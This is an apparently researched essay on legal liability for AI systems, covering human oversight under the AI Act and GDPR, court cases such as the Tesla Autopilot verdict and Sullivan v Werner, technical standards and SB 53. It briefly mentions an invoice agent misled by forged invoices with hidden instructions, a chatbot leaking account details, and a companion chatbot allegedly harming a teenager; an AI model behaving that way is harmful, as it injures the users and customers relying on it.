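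The hardest case is one where the company did its work well. Suppose it hired two outside teams, gave them a month, fixed every weakness they found and told its customers what it had not tested. The fraudster then used a method that neither team had thought of. If the company had promised that the agent was secure, it could lose anyway, as the builder in the Gosport cladding case did under its strict duty. But it promised adequate testing, so the judge could find a breach only by deciding that a competent tester should have thought of the method. One expert would call the method an obvious variation on a known attack, and the other would point out that two professional teams had missed it.

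## How would a court decide whether human oversight was meaningful?

The company behind the invoice agent could have told its customers to have a clerk approve every large payment. If a clerk had then approved the $2 million payment to the fraudster, the two sides would argue about whether clicking "approve" counts as human oversight.

### Presence, power and effect

Some oversight clauses require only that a person takes part, in which case the clerk's click is enough. Others require the person to have the power and the information to intervene, so the clerk would need to be able to block a payment and see the supplier's usual account number next to the new one. The most demanding clauses require the oversight to work, meaning that clerks stop most of the wrong payments.

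A human reviewer can be present and still be unable to correct a system's mistakes. Suppose the supermarket chain's recruiters review everyone the ranking system shortlists and may remove anyone. Applicants with career gaps rarely reach the shortlist, so the recruiters never see the system's worst mistakes.

Article 14 of the AI Act mainly concerns the power of the people overseeing a high-risk system, who must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, points out that a person who is merely present does not satisfy this. He cites the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, under which adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk class if that person cannot overturn its output in practice. Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight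 to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Whether Article 14 also demands results depends on how a court reads "effectively". The article requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that a warning in the manual is not enough. Because the oversight has to be effective, somebody must also check whether the warning had any effect.

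The developer could answer that it designs the screen and writes the instructions, but its customer decides how many cases each employee reviews in a day. That is a fair point, because tiredness, workload and poor training can all cause automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier would hold the customer responsible for the causes it controls, although Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. On a literal reading, any human involvement would take a decision outside the article. Courts have required more than that, but the article still does not require the human to decide well. If a recruiter reads every application carefully and chooses badly, the decision is still hers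 and not based solely on automated processing.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a similar idea to Britain's version of the GDPR. A decision is now "solely" automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act does not define "meaningful" any further, though ministers can make regulations about what counts. Until they do, British judges have another open-ended clause to interpret, and the European cases are an obvious source of guidance.

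### Uber's reviewers and a German credit score

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by several Uber drivers who had lost their accounts after the company's software flagged possible fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, so the decisions were not solely automated. The judges thought the human involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not explained how well qualified the reviewers were, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts.

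The court could decide without knowing how the fraud software worked, because it looked at what the reviewers could have added. Uber, which had all the records, had not shown that they added anything. A company that wants to rely on human review should therefore keep evidence of what its reviewers read, whom they asked and how often they disagreed with the software.

In a parallel judgment on Ola, another ride-hailing company, the same court applied Article 22 to automated profiles of drivers, including a score for how likely each was to commit fraud. Such a score can affect a driver's work even if nobody ever decides to dismiss him.

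The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA said that it only calculated scores and the lender made the decisions. The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

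Laux and Ruschemeier read the ruling to mean that this is true even if the lender's employee has real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could meet Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. The supermarket chain's recruiters might be well trained and free to ignore the ranking, but if they follow it 99% of the time, a court could find that the ranking system made the decisions.

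Recruiters who follow a ranking 99% of the time may be deferring to it, or they may have judged each applicant independently and agreed. The deciding question in the SCHUFA ruling was how much the outcome depended on the score, and a high rate of agreement is only indirect evidence of that.

### A human check on facial recognition

The human check in *Bridges v South Wales Police* (2020) may well have been genuine. The police used live facial recognition in Cardiff to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. When the software reported a match, an officer looked at the two faces before the police stopped anyone.

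The Court of Appeal in London still ruled against the police. Public bodies in Britain have a duty to consider how their actions affect equality, and the force lost on this point because it had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. The judges did not accept the officer's check as a substitute for investigating, partly because people misidentify faces too. The manufacturer's refusal to share details of its training data for commercial reasons did not help the police either.

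Having officers check the software's matches may not remove its bias. Suppose the software wrongly matches 10 of every 10,000 men and 50 of every 10,000 women, and officers reject 80% of the wrong matches in both groups. The police would then stop two innocent men and ten innocent women. The officers would have prevented most of the errors, but a woman would still be five times as likely as a man to be stopped by mistake.

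The equality duty applies only to public bodies in Britain, so *Bridges* does not bind a court applying the AI Act. Its reasoning would still be useful. A developer that skipped its accuracy tests under Article 15 could hardly excuse itself by pointing to the human oversight that Article 14 requires anyway.

### How readily people accept a machine's suggestion

Bauer cites a 2023 randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, both with and without help from AI. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made when using the AI.

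The figure is a share of the errors, not of all the diagnoses, so the clinicians may have done better overall with the AI than without it. It also comes from one task. The biggest difficulty for a court may be that the figure is just under half. If a patient could prove only that a clinician using this AI missed her injury, the experiment would not make automation bias the more likely explanation, even if the judge accepted it as a guide to her case, so she would need evidence about the particular clinician and scan.

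Bauer argues that people get worse at overseeing a system when it rarely makes mistakes. A clerk who sees one wrong payment a month gets little practice at spotting errors and has little reason to expect one on any given day. If Bauer is right, a developer could make its customers' oversight worse just by improving its agent.

Laux and Ruschemeier warn that people who hear too much about automation bias may start to reject an AI system's good suggestions, which can also violate the rights of the person concerned. The AI Act, which they believe is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly, names only over-reliance. They read this choice as a preference for human error over machine error.

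### A driver with a hand on the wheel

A Florida jury considered what amounted to automation bias in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and keeps its distance from other cars, but the driver must supervise it constantly. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour, above Autopilot's limit of 45 on that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing nearby, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

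McGee was present and had the power to intervene. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet if he had looked up. The parties disputed whether Tesla should have done more to make sure he was looking.

Tesla's car checked a driver's attention by measuring torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. Mary "Missy" Cummings, an engineering professor who gave evidence for the victims, thought this made the design defective. She relied partly on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes and had called torque a "poor surrogate" for a driver's engagement. She preferred cameras that watch the driver's face. Tesla replied that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel during the last 20 seconds, so a complaint about slow hands-off warnings was irrelevant. The victims' lawyers argued that this supported their case, because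 the system could not detect that a man with a hand on the wheel was looking at the floor.

The best evidence about McGee himself came from Tesla's records. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) notes that in three months of ownership he had 23 "strikeouts", in which the car disabled Autopilot because he was inattentive. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the drive that ended in the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. The victims' other expert, Alan Moore, said Tesla could have disabled Autopilot's steering for a week after three strikeouts.

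Moore also thought the car should have sounded an alarm. It had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Chevrolet and a pedestrian, but it neither braked nor sounded a warning. Cummings reported that the car recognised the stop sign from 61 metres away, which left a little over two seconds at that speed. Moore believed that a warning at the moment of detection would have given McGee time to avoid the crash or at least slow down considerably.

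Both experts conceded points about causation. People drop phones in ordinary cars, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Cummings admitted that it would be speculative to say whether McGee would have had his phone in his hand without Autopilot. She also had no study showing that Tesla drivers reach for dropped objects more often than others. Judge Beth Bloom still let the claim go to trial. The victims did not have to rule out every other explanation, and McGee had testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

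In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla was to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury could therefore hold the driver mainly to blame and still make the company pay for a design that let his attention lapse.

The percentages do not show how much of Tesla's one-third share of the fault was due to its driver monitoring. The victims said the car lacked a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to monitor them, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Marquette Law School infers that the jury accepted the main arguments about road limits and driver attention. A company designing an oversight system would learn little from the verdict about whether a camera alone would have been enough.

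Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026)). Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that camera monitoring was neither customary nor widely available in 2019, and that Florida law judges a product by the knowledge of its time. This is a serious objection to any argument based on what carmakers do now, but a weaker one to an argument based on the crash investigators' advice, because they had recommended better ways of sensing drivers' engagement about two years before the crash and Tesla had not replied. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict overturned or the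 punitive damages cut (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

### Proving that oversight failed

McGee's 23 strikeouts were unusually helpful evidence. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, because psychologists usually establish a bias from many decisions, often in experiments. A clerk who approves one forged invoice may have trusted the agent too much, or she may have checked carefully and been fooled by a good forgery.

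A court could order a re-enactment in which clerks process similar invoices with and without the agent's recommendation. Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to be too slow and expensive in most cases. No standardised test for automation bias exists yet, and they point out that psychologists still dispute how accurately a well-known test for unconscious social bias predicts behaviour. They think the practical option is for an expert to examine the conditions in which people worked, using the records that the AI Act requires.

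| Evidence | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Whether reviewers ever disagree with the system | It also depends on how often the system is wrong |
| Time per decision | Whether reviewers had time to read the file | Easy cases take less time, and some people read the file beforehand |
| Training | Whether reviewers knew the system's weaknesses | Attending a course is not the same as understanding it |
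| Authority | Whether reviewers could override the system without a manager's permission or a missed target | People may have power on paper and be afraid to use it |
| Planted errors | How many known mistakes reviewers catch | The planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones |

A judge can interpret some of this evidence without a psychologist's help. If the log shows that a recruiter approved 900 recommendations in an hour, she spent an average of four seconds on each, and the judge can test whether that is long enough to read an application. But most records will be less extreme, and the override rate in particular is easy to misread.

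### What a 1% override rate shows

Suppose that at each of two companies, recruiters review 10,000 recommendations from a ranking system and override 100 of them. At the first company, the system is nearly always right and the recruiters are careful. At the second, the system is wrong a tenth of the time, and the recruiters choose which 100 to override more or less at random, so that they appear to be doing something.

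| | Careful recruiters | Careless recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 110 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 99 | 10 |
| Right recommendations overridden | 1 | 90 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 1% |
| Errors left uncorrected | 11 | 990 |

If the system is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers override a share *c* of its wrong recommendations and a share *f* of its right ones, the override rate is *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*. A court that knows only this rate cannot work out *e*, *c* or *f*. When *c* and *f* are equal, as they are for the careless recruiters, the override rate stays the same however often the system is wrong.

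A company can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by mixing recommendations it knows to be wrong into their ordinary work. Airports test luggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. Twenty planted errors would be enough to tell the careful recruiters from the careless ones, because the careful recruiters would catch about 18 and the careless ones would have an 82% chance of catching none. Distinguishing reviewers who catch 90% of errors from those who catch 80% would take a hundred or more planted errors.

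Reviewers who know they are being tested may concentrate harder than usual, a weakness this test shares with AI evaluations, so the company should not announce when it is planting errors. The company also has to intercept the planted cases before they affect a real applicant. Results from before the dispute are much stronger evidence, because a test run after the lawsuit starts shows how reviewers behave when they know a court will examine their work.

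Bauer, who also runs a compliance consultancy, is more pessimistic about checking oversight directly. A regulator can see that a company assigned and trained somebody, but he thinks such procedures are a poor guide to whether that person could step in. He would instead have suppliers promise to pay if the human fallback fails. If customers can prove a failure only half the time, the promised payment has to be twice the loss to compensate them on average. English courts can enforce a payment larger than the loss if it is not out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. In Bauer's model, courts recognise working oversight as such an interest only once buyers are paying for it, and buyers pay for it only if they expect courts to enforce the promise. He knows of no court that has recognised this interest, and he chose the model's numbers by calibration, so the model is a prediction of what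 would happen if one did. Planted errors seem to address his problem more directly wherever people agree on what an error is.

People can reasonably disagree about whether some decisions are right. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose developer calls a shortlist unfair if any group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the shortlist fails the developer's test, though it would have passed with one more woman. A recruiter might reasonably conclude that the shortlist was fair, and EU discrimination law would not bind her to the developer's threshold. If she approved it, an expert would have to decide that she was wrong before calling her approval automation bias.

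## Does meeting or missing a standard decide who is liable?

The recruiter could ignore the developer's 80% threshold because no law made it binding. Most technical standards are also voluntary. But when an AI system injures somebody, the developer will usually want to show that it met a standard, and the injured person will look for one that it didn't meet. In most courts, this evidence helps the side that presents it but isn't enough to win the case.

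### Careless conduct and unsafe products

Someone hurt by a product can usually sue for negligence or for a design defect. Negligence depends on the maker's conduct, so a company that makes a melanoma app would lose if it fell below the standard of care when it built or tested the app. Under a design defect claim, the company can be liable if the app is unsafe, no matter how careful the company was. Lawyers call this strict liability.

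American courts mainly use two tests for a design defect. Under one, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, the risk-utility test, courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of the harm against the burden of preventing it. Some states also require the injured person to identify a reasonable alternative design, such as a version of the app that rejects blurred photographs.

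A technical standard is easy to use in a negligence claim, as evidence of what careful developers do. It is harder to use in a defect claim, because that claim is about the product the company sold, and following a standard is part of the company's conduct.

### Two tugs without radios

American lawyers trace the usual rule to a shipping case. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow. Four other tows had taken shelter. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) wrote that the trial judge blamed the tugs because they had no working radios to hear the weather forecast.

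Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, a case brief for an economics course, reproduces the judgment's famous passage. Judge Learned Hand ruled against a tugboat owner, writing that a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting new devices and that "Courts must in the end say what is required".

Hand wrote that there was "no custom at all" on radios. One company supplied them to its tugs, and the others left it to their crews. He thought it was enough that some owners had considered radios necessary, since "they were right, and the others too slack". Hurwitz and Lu instead describe the industry's custom as going without radios, which would make Hand's decision a bold one.

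That reasoning may suit AI better than the famous sentence does. Few precautions in AI are universal, and a claimant will often find one developer that took a precaution and another that did not. But it would be unfair to hold every company to the habits of the most cautious one. Hand also relied on radios being cheap, reasonably reliable and a great protection. Testing the invoice agent on fifty forged invoices for $250 would fit that description, but delaying a product for a year to run three million tests would not.

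Breaking a law is more serious than ignoring a custom. An American court may treat breaking a safety law, such as by driving at night without headlights, as negligence in itself if the law aims to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. But in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient sued a man who had treated her without a medical licence, and New York's highest court held that the missing licence did not show that the treatment was careless. Hurwitz and Lu suggest that an AI company that missed the EU's preferred standards but followed comparable ones from elsewhere might be in a similar position.

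Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of American law by legal scholars that many courts follow, has the same imbalance. A product that violates an applicable safety law or regulation is defective with respect to the risks that law or regulation covers. If the product complies, the court considers this but can still find it defective. The section covers only laws and regulations, so a company that followed a voluntary document such as ISO/IEC 42001 can hardly expect better treatment.

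### What 107 cases show

Hurwitz and Lu conclude from a survey of American court decisions that meeting a standard almost never settles who is liable, and that missing one is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" close to "liability", read the results, and kept 107 cases that discussed standards in a relevant way.

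The cases show how many different things a party may try to prove with the same kind of document.

| What a party wanted to prove | Case | What the court did |
|---|---|---|
| The maker was careless or the product defective | *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* | Let jurors consider ISO standards, but a violation did not settle the matter |
| A safer design was possible | *Sappington v. Skyjack* | Allowed the use of a standard that appeared after the product was made |
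| The industry knew of a danger | *Fillingane v. Siemens* | Refused to infer from a 1975 standard what was widely known in 1974 |
| The user was to blame | *Whyte v. Stanley Works* | Excluded a standard on hammers, since jurors might think it bound the user |
| The company misled customers | *Herrera v. Sherrill* | Let experts say that the company advertised compliance without testing for it |
| The company deserved no extra punishment | *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* | Rejected punitive damages because the forklift met the standards |

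*Sappington* and *Fillingane* matter most for a technology that changes quickly. Suppose a technical standard published in 2028 requires developers of payment software to test for hidden instructions. The customer who lost $2 million to a forged invoice in 2026 could use the standard to show that such tests were possible, but it would be poor evidence that the developer should have known about the danger in 2026.

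Courts also consider whom a standard is meant to bind. Some have refused to use workplace safety rules against a machine's manufacturer because those rules bind employers. If one company trained the model behind the bank's leaking chatbot and another built the chatbot, those two companies and the bank could each argue that the standard was written for one of the others.

Hurwitz and Lu say that their survey sample is not comprehensive and is too small for econometric analysis. It contains only reported American decisions that used certain phrases, so it misses cases that settled early and most jury verdicts that produced no written opinion. They set out to classify how standards are used, so "almost never" is a judgment from reading the cases, not a measured rate.

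They also disclose that they used ChatGPT to look for patterns in their case summaries and to write the first draft of the two parts that report the survey and apply it to AI. Hurwitz then revised the draft. They asked ChatGPT to look for invented cases, but at least one false citation remained. A footnote cites *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, which combines the names of two cases, one from Pennsylvania and one from New York, that the article cites correctly elsewhere. This error is a good reason to check any single case before relying on it. The main finding is safer to rely on because *The T.J. Hooper* and the *Restatement* both support it.

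### A scaffold that the jury could not hear was certified

Pennsylvania courts often don't let juries hear that a product met a standard. Michael Sullivan was badly hurt when the platform of a mobile scaffold collapsed under him. He sued the manufacturer, Werner, arguing that a user could accidentally turn the pins that held the platform in place. The trial judge did not let Werner's expert testify that the design met federal workplace rules and the standards of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). When the jurors asked to examine a scaffold, the defence lawyers had to cover its certification stickers. The jury awarded Sullivan $2.5 million.

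The state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict. In *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, Mundy (2023) reasoned that strict liability applies even to a manufacturer that took "all possible care". A certificate shows how the company behaved and what an outside organisation thought of the product, and in her view neither helps a jury weigh the product's risks. She added that the manufacturer could presumably still show the jury the features that made the scaffold compliant.

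Hurwitz and Lu report this as the court's holding, but only three of the six justices joined the opinion. Donohue (2023) cast the fourth vote for the result in *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, but for a narrower reason, which was that Werner had never given the trial judge the ANSI standard or explained how it was developed. Donohue looked at an ANSI standard for ladders. An association of ladder makers and suppliers had paid for it, manufacturers tested their own ladders on an "honor system", and the standard was based on designs already in use. Meeting a standard like that may show only that the manufacturer did what its competitors did.

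In *Sullivan v. Werner Company*, Todd (2023) and one other justice dissented, objecting to a categorical ban on evidence of compliance with standards. Faegre Drinker's *Pennsylvania stays in a minority of two states in prohibiting evidence* notes that the split vote leaves the rule uncertain and that nearly every other state lets jurors hear such evidence.

Under Mundy's approach, the maker of the melanoma app could not tell a jury that its app had met a technical standard, but it could probably say that the app found 92 of 100 melanomas in a test. The jury would learn more about the app from the test result than from the certificate, but would find it harder to decide whether 92 was good enough without hearing what pass mark specialists had chosen. Donohue's questions seem more useful for AI, because a judge who knows who wrote a standard, who checked compliance and whether the standard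 only described existing products can tell whether the jury should hear about it.

### Where compliance counts for more

Legislators can give compliance more weight than courts do. According to Hurwitz and Lu, a Michigan law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the relevant federal safety standards, though the injured person can rebut this. Texas has a similar presumption. In *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021), the claimants rebutted it with evidence that a federal car safety standard was inadequate to protect the public. Michigan once went further for medicines. A law its courts applied in a 2003 case shielded makers of drugs approved by the federal regulator from liability outright, with some exceptions.

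Federal rules can also displace a state claim entirely, which American lawyers call preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the claimant argued that her car should have had an airbag. The Supreme Court blocked the claim because the federal regulator had deliberately let carmakers choose among several safety designs, and a jury verdict requiring airbags would have removed that choice. It did so even though, under the federal vehicle safety law, compliance does not exempt anyone from ordinary liability. Hurwitz and Lu stress that such cases are exceptional, because courts usually want a clear sign that Congress or the regulator meant to displace state law.

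AI developers can rarely use these protections yet. Each depends on a standard that a public authority has adopted, and NIST's framework for managing AI risk is voluntary.

### A wind farm built to a faulty standard

In contract cases, meeting a technical standard may not protect a contractor from liability, even if the standard was wrong and nobody was careless. The Danish contractor MT Højgaard agreed to design and install the foundations for two offshore wind farms at Robin Rigg, in the Solway Firth. According to Hill Dickinson's *MT Højgaard A/S -v- E.ON*, the contract required the design to follow J101, an international standard from the certification company Det Norske Veritas. The same paragraph of the contract also required that the design "shall ensure a lifetime of 20 years in every aspect without planned replacement".

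Højgaard followed J101, but the standard contained a serious error. Soon after the work was finished, the grouted joints began to fail, and the sections they held in place slipped down the steel piles. Repairs cost €26.25 million, according to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017).

The trial court found that the contractor, Højgaard, had not been negligent but had still broken the contract, according to Gowling WLG's *Breach of contract despite absence of negligence*. The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2017), the Supreme Court then ruled unanimously against Højgaard because the foundations did not have a 20-year lifetime and their design could not ensure one.

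In the dispute over cladding in Gosport, the builder lost because it had not met the criteria in the experts' report. Højgaard met the standard in its contract but still lost, because it had also promised a result, and meeting the standard did not excuse failing to deliver the result.

A bank could easily sign a contract like this for a chatbot. One clause might require the developer to test the chatbot according to a named technical standard, and another might state that it "shall not disclose customers' account details". If the standard didn't cover leaks through uploaded documents, the developer could pass every test and still be liable for even one such leak. The developer can avoid this risk by having the contract state that following the standard is enough. The bank would then bear the cost of any mistake in the standard, and might want a lower price in return.

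### Europe's new presumptions

The European Union's new directive on defective products eases the claimant's burden of proof. Member states must make it part of national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A correction published in May clarified that the directive covers products that reach the market from that date.

The directive expressly counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's ability to keep learning, relevant safety requirements and the needs of its intended users. A product is not defective merely because a better version came out later.

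Under Article 9, a claimant needs a plausible case to obtain the company's evidence, and the court must take trade secrets into account. The court can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form rather than just hand over millions of lines of test logs. Article 10 contains several presumptions.

| What the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | A defect |
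| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | A defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | That the defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut every one of them.

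The European Court of Justice had already moved in this direction in two rulings. In 2015, according to Chambers, it held that a pacemaker could count as defective if its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. This reasoning should be even easier to apply to AI, because every customer using the same version of an app runs the same model. In 2017 the Court allowed national judges to infer defects and causation in vaccine cases from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus.

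### A missed melanoma

Suppose a company launches its melanoma app in the EU in January 2027. A woman with dark skin photographs a mole, and the app labels it harmless. Nine months later, a doctor diagnoses her with melanoma that has spread. Without the presumptions, the hardest thing to prove might be why the model misjudged her photograph, because even experts with full access to the model might be unable to explain it.

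She gives the court the photograph, the app's answer and a dermatologist's opinion that the mole looked suspicious. That is probably enough to make her claim plausible, so the court orders the company to disclose its test results for different skin colours. If the company has the results and refuses, the court presumes a defect without needing to understand the model. The company then has to prove that the app was safe enough.

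If the company never tested the app on dark skin, it has no results to withhold, so this presumption does not apply. This leaves a developer that avoided testing better off than one that tested and hid the results. The woman's best reply would be that medical device law required the missing test. Breaching a mandatory safety requirement also leads to a presumption of defect. The AI Act's accuracy requirement will not help her, since it does not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

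Now suppose the company discloses everything, and the results show that the app finds 90% of melanomas on light skin but only 60% on dark skin. The woman argues that she was entitled to expect 90% too. Of 100 melanomas like hers, the app misses 40, whereas an app that met her expectation would miss 10. If the better app also caught every melanoma that the real one caught, it would find 30 of the 40 that the real one missed, so the chance that it would have found hers is 75%.

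If the better app finds a share *b* of melanomas and the real one a share *r*, the chance that the better app would have caught a melanoma the real one missed is (*b* − *r*) / (1 − *r*). If the real app had found 82% on dark skin, that chance would be only 8/18, or 44%. The woman would then need further evidence, such as evidence that the app usually recognises moles like hers on lighter skin.

At 75%, she can say that a causal link is likely, and the court can presume one if full proof would be excessively difficult. The court then doesn't have to find out what happened inside the model, but it still has to make the same value judgment as before about whether she was entitled to expect 90%. The presumptions help much more with missing facts than with open-ended clauses.

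The company could still defend itself by showing that her photograph was too blurred to use, or that treatment nine months earlier would have made no difference. It could also try to prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that would be difficult if a simple comparison of skin colours would have revealed it.

Following a harmonised standard would give the company limited protection. Such a standard is voluntary, so missing it does not by itself create a presumption of defect. Meeting it would make it harder for the woman to show that the app broke the law the standard supports, but she could still argue that the app was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Under the directive, a company is not liable for a defect that results from complying with legal requirements, but this defence would probably not help a company that chose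 to follow a voluntary standard.

The business that lost $2 million to a forged invoice could not claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons, so it would have to rely on its contract.

### A chatbot and a teenager

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the best-known American injury case about a chatbot, began before any settled technical standard existed for such products. A mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had formed a relationship with an AI companion made by Character.AI. She alleged that the company could have foreseen the harm and had failed to design the product to protect young users. In May 2025 a federal judge let the main claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech.

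No court decided whether the safeguards were adequate. Hurwitz and Lu cite reports from January 2026 that the parties had settled this and related cases on undisclosed terms. Hurwitz and Lu expect early settlements to slow the law's development, though companies may still change their products to avoid future lawsuits.

Without a standard, a trial would probably have resembled the dispute over the tugs' radios. The mother's lawyers could have asked whether any competitor restricted conversations with minors or alerted someone when a user mentioned self-harm. If Character.AI had added such safeguards later, the company would have objected to the jury hearing about them. American courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of earlier fault, because that would discourage repairs, but they may accept it as proof that the repair was possible.

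A similar claim in the EU over a product launched after 8 December 2026 would have a clearer legal basis. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, and a court would have to consider the specific needs of teenagers if the product was intended for them. The parties would also have less reason to argue about whether a chatbot is a product or a service, which American courts have not settled. The family would still have to show what protection a teenager was entitled to expect.

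### Should certified developers be safe from lawsuits?

Some lawyers want compliance to count for more. Marchant (2025), in *Swords and Shields*, proposes giving makers of self-driving cars a partial shield against liability if they follow private safety standards, and counting it against them if they don't. He argues that jurors will struggle to judge such cars without a benchmark, and that manufacturers now have little incentive to commit to the standards.

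Marchant does not think government tests would be adequate. Federal vehicle standards have to use objective tests that anyone can repeat. A manufacturer could easily design a car to pass them, but the danger lies in situations the car has never encountered. Private committees can write standards that cover more than fixed tests do, and can revise them faster. Marchant chairs a committee writing a standard on how organisations should govern AI, so he knows the process well but is not a neutral observer. He accepts that some products have no standard, others have several inconsistent ones, and standards can go out of date.

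A complete safe harbour, a rule that certified developers cannot be liable, would shift the loss from a faulty standard onto the people harmed. In the wind farm case, J101 was wrong, and the contractor that relied on it had to pay. If a standard for melanoma apps were wrong and the developer had a safe harbour, the patients would bear the loss. They had no part in writing the standard and no way of noticing the mistake, while the developer could at least test its product against something else. A complete safe harbour would also remove much of the developer's reason to run such tests.

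A partial shield is easier to defend. Legislators could limit it to punitive damages, which punish a company instead of compensating the victim. *Hernandez* and several other cases in Hurwitz and Lu's survey already offer some support for this. The protection would matter to companies, since punitive damages made up most of the verdict against Tesla. Alternatively, legislators could copy Texas's presumption, which would still let the victim prove that the standard was inadequate.

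Either version would save a court work only if the standard is precise. Suppose a standard required a melanoma app to find at least 85% of melanomas in each of several skin colours, in a test run by an outside laboratory. The court could check whether the version the patient used had passed. But if it required only "appropriate" testing and "adequate" management of risks, the parties would argue about whether the developer had complied, and the judge would have to interpret the kind of open-ended clause the safe harbour was supposed to avoid.

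## Can a developer be held to a safety framework it wrote itself?

California lets each large AI developer write its own safety framework, a published document on how it tests its most capable models and which safeguards it will apply, and then requires the developer to follow it. This avoids some of the arguments about what counts as "appropriate" testing, because a court can ask whether the developer did what it promised. If the promise is clear, that is usually easier than deciding whether a model was safe enough.

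### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came into force in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that build the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous, how it uses outside assessors, and how it manages risks from models that its own staff use. The framework must deal with catastrophic risk, which California (2025) defined as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

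When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of the assessments it made under the framework and of their results. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about whether it followed the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This exception covers only statements, so a developer that honestly misread its own framework might avoid a penalty for claiming to have followed it and still owe one for not following it.

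Under California's SB 53, the penalty can reach $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. A campaign group that discovers a developer has broken its own framework can publicise the breach but cannot sue under the law.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. Developers must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations. The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Hochul and legislators agreed to remove that ban, which would have been the hardest part of the Act for a court to apply.

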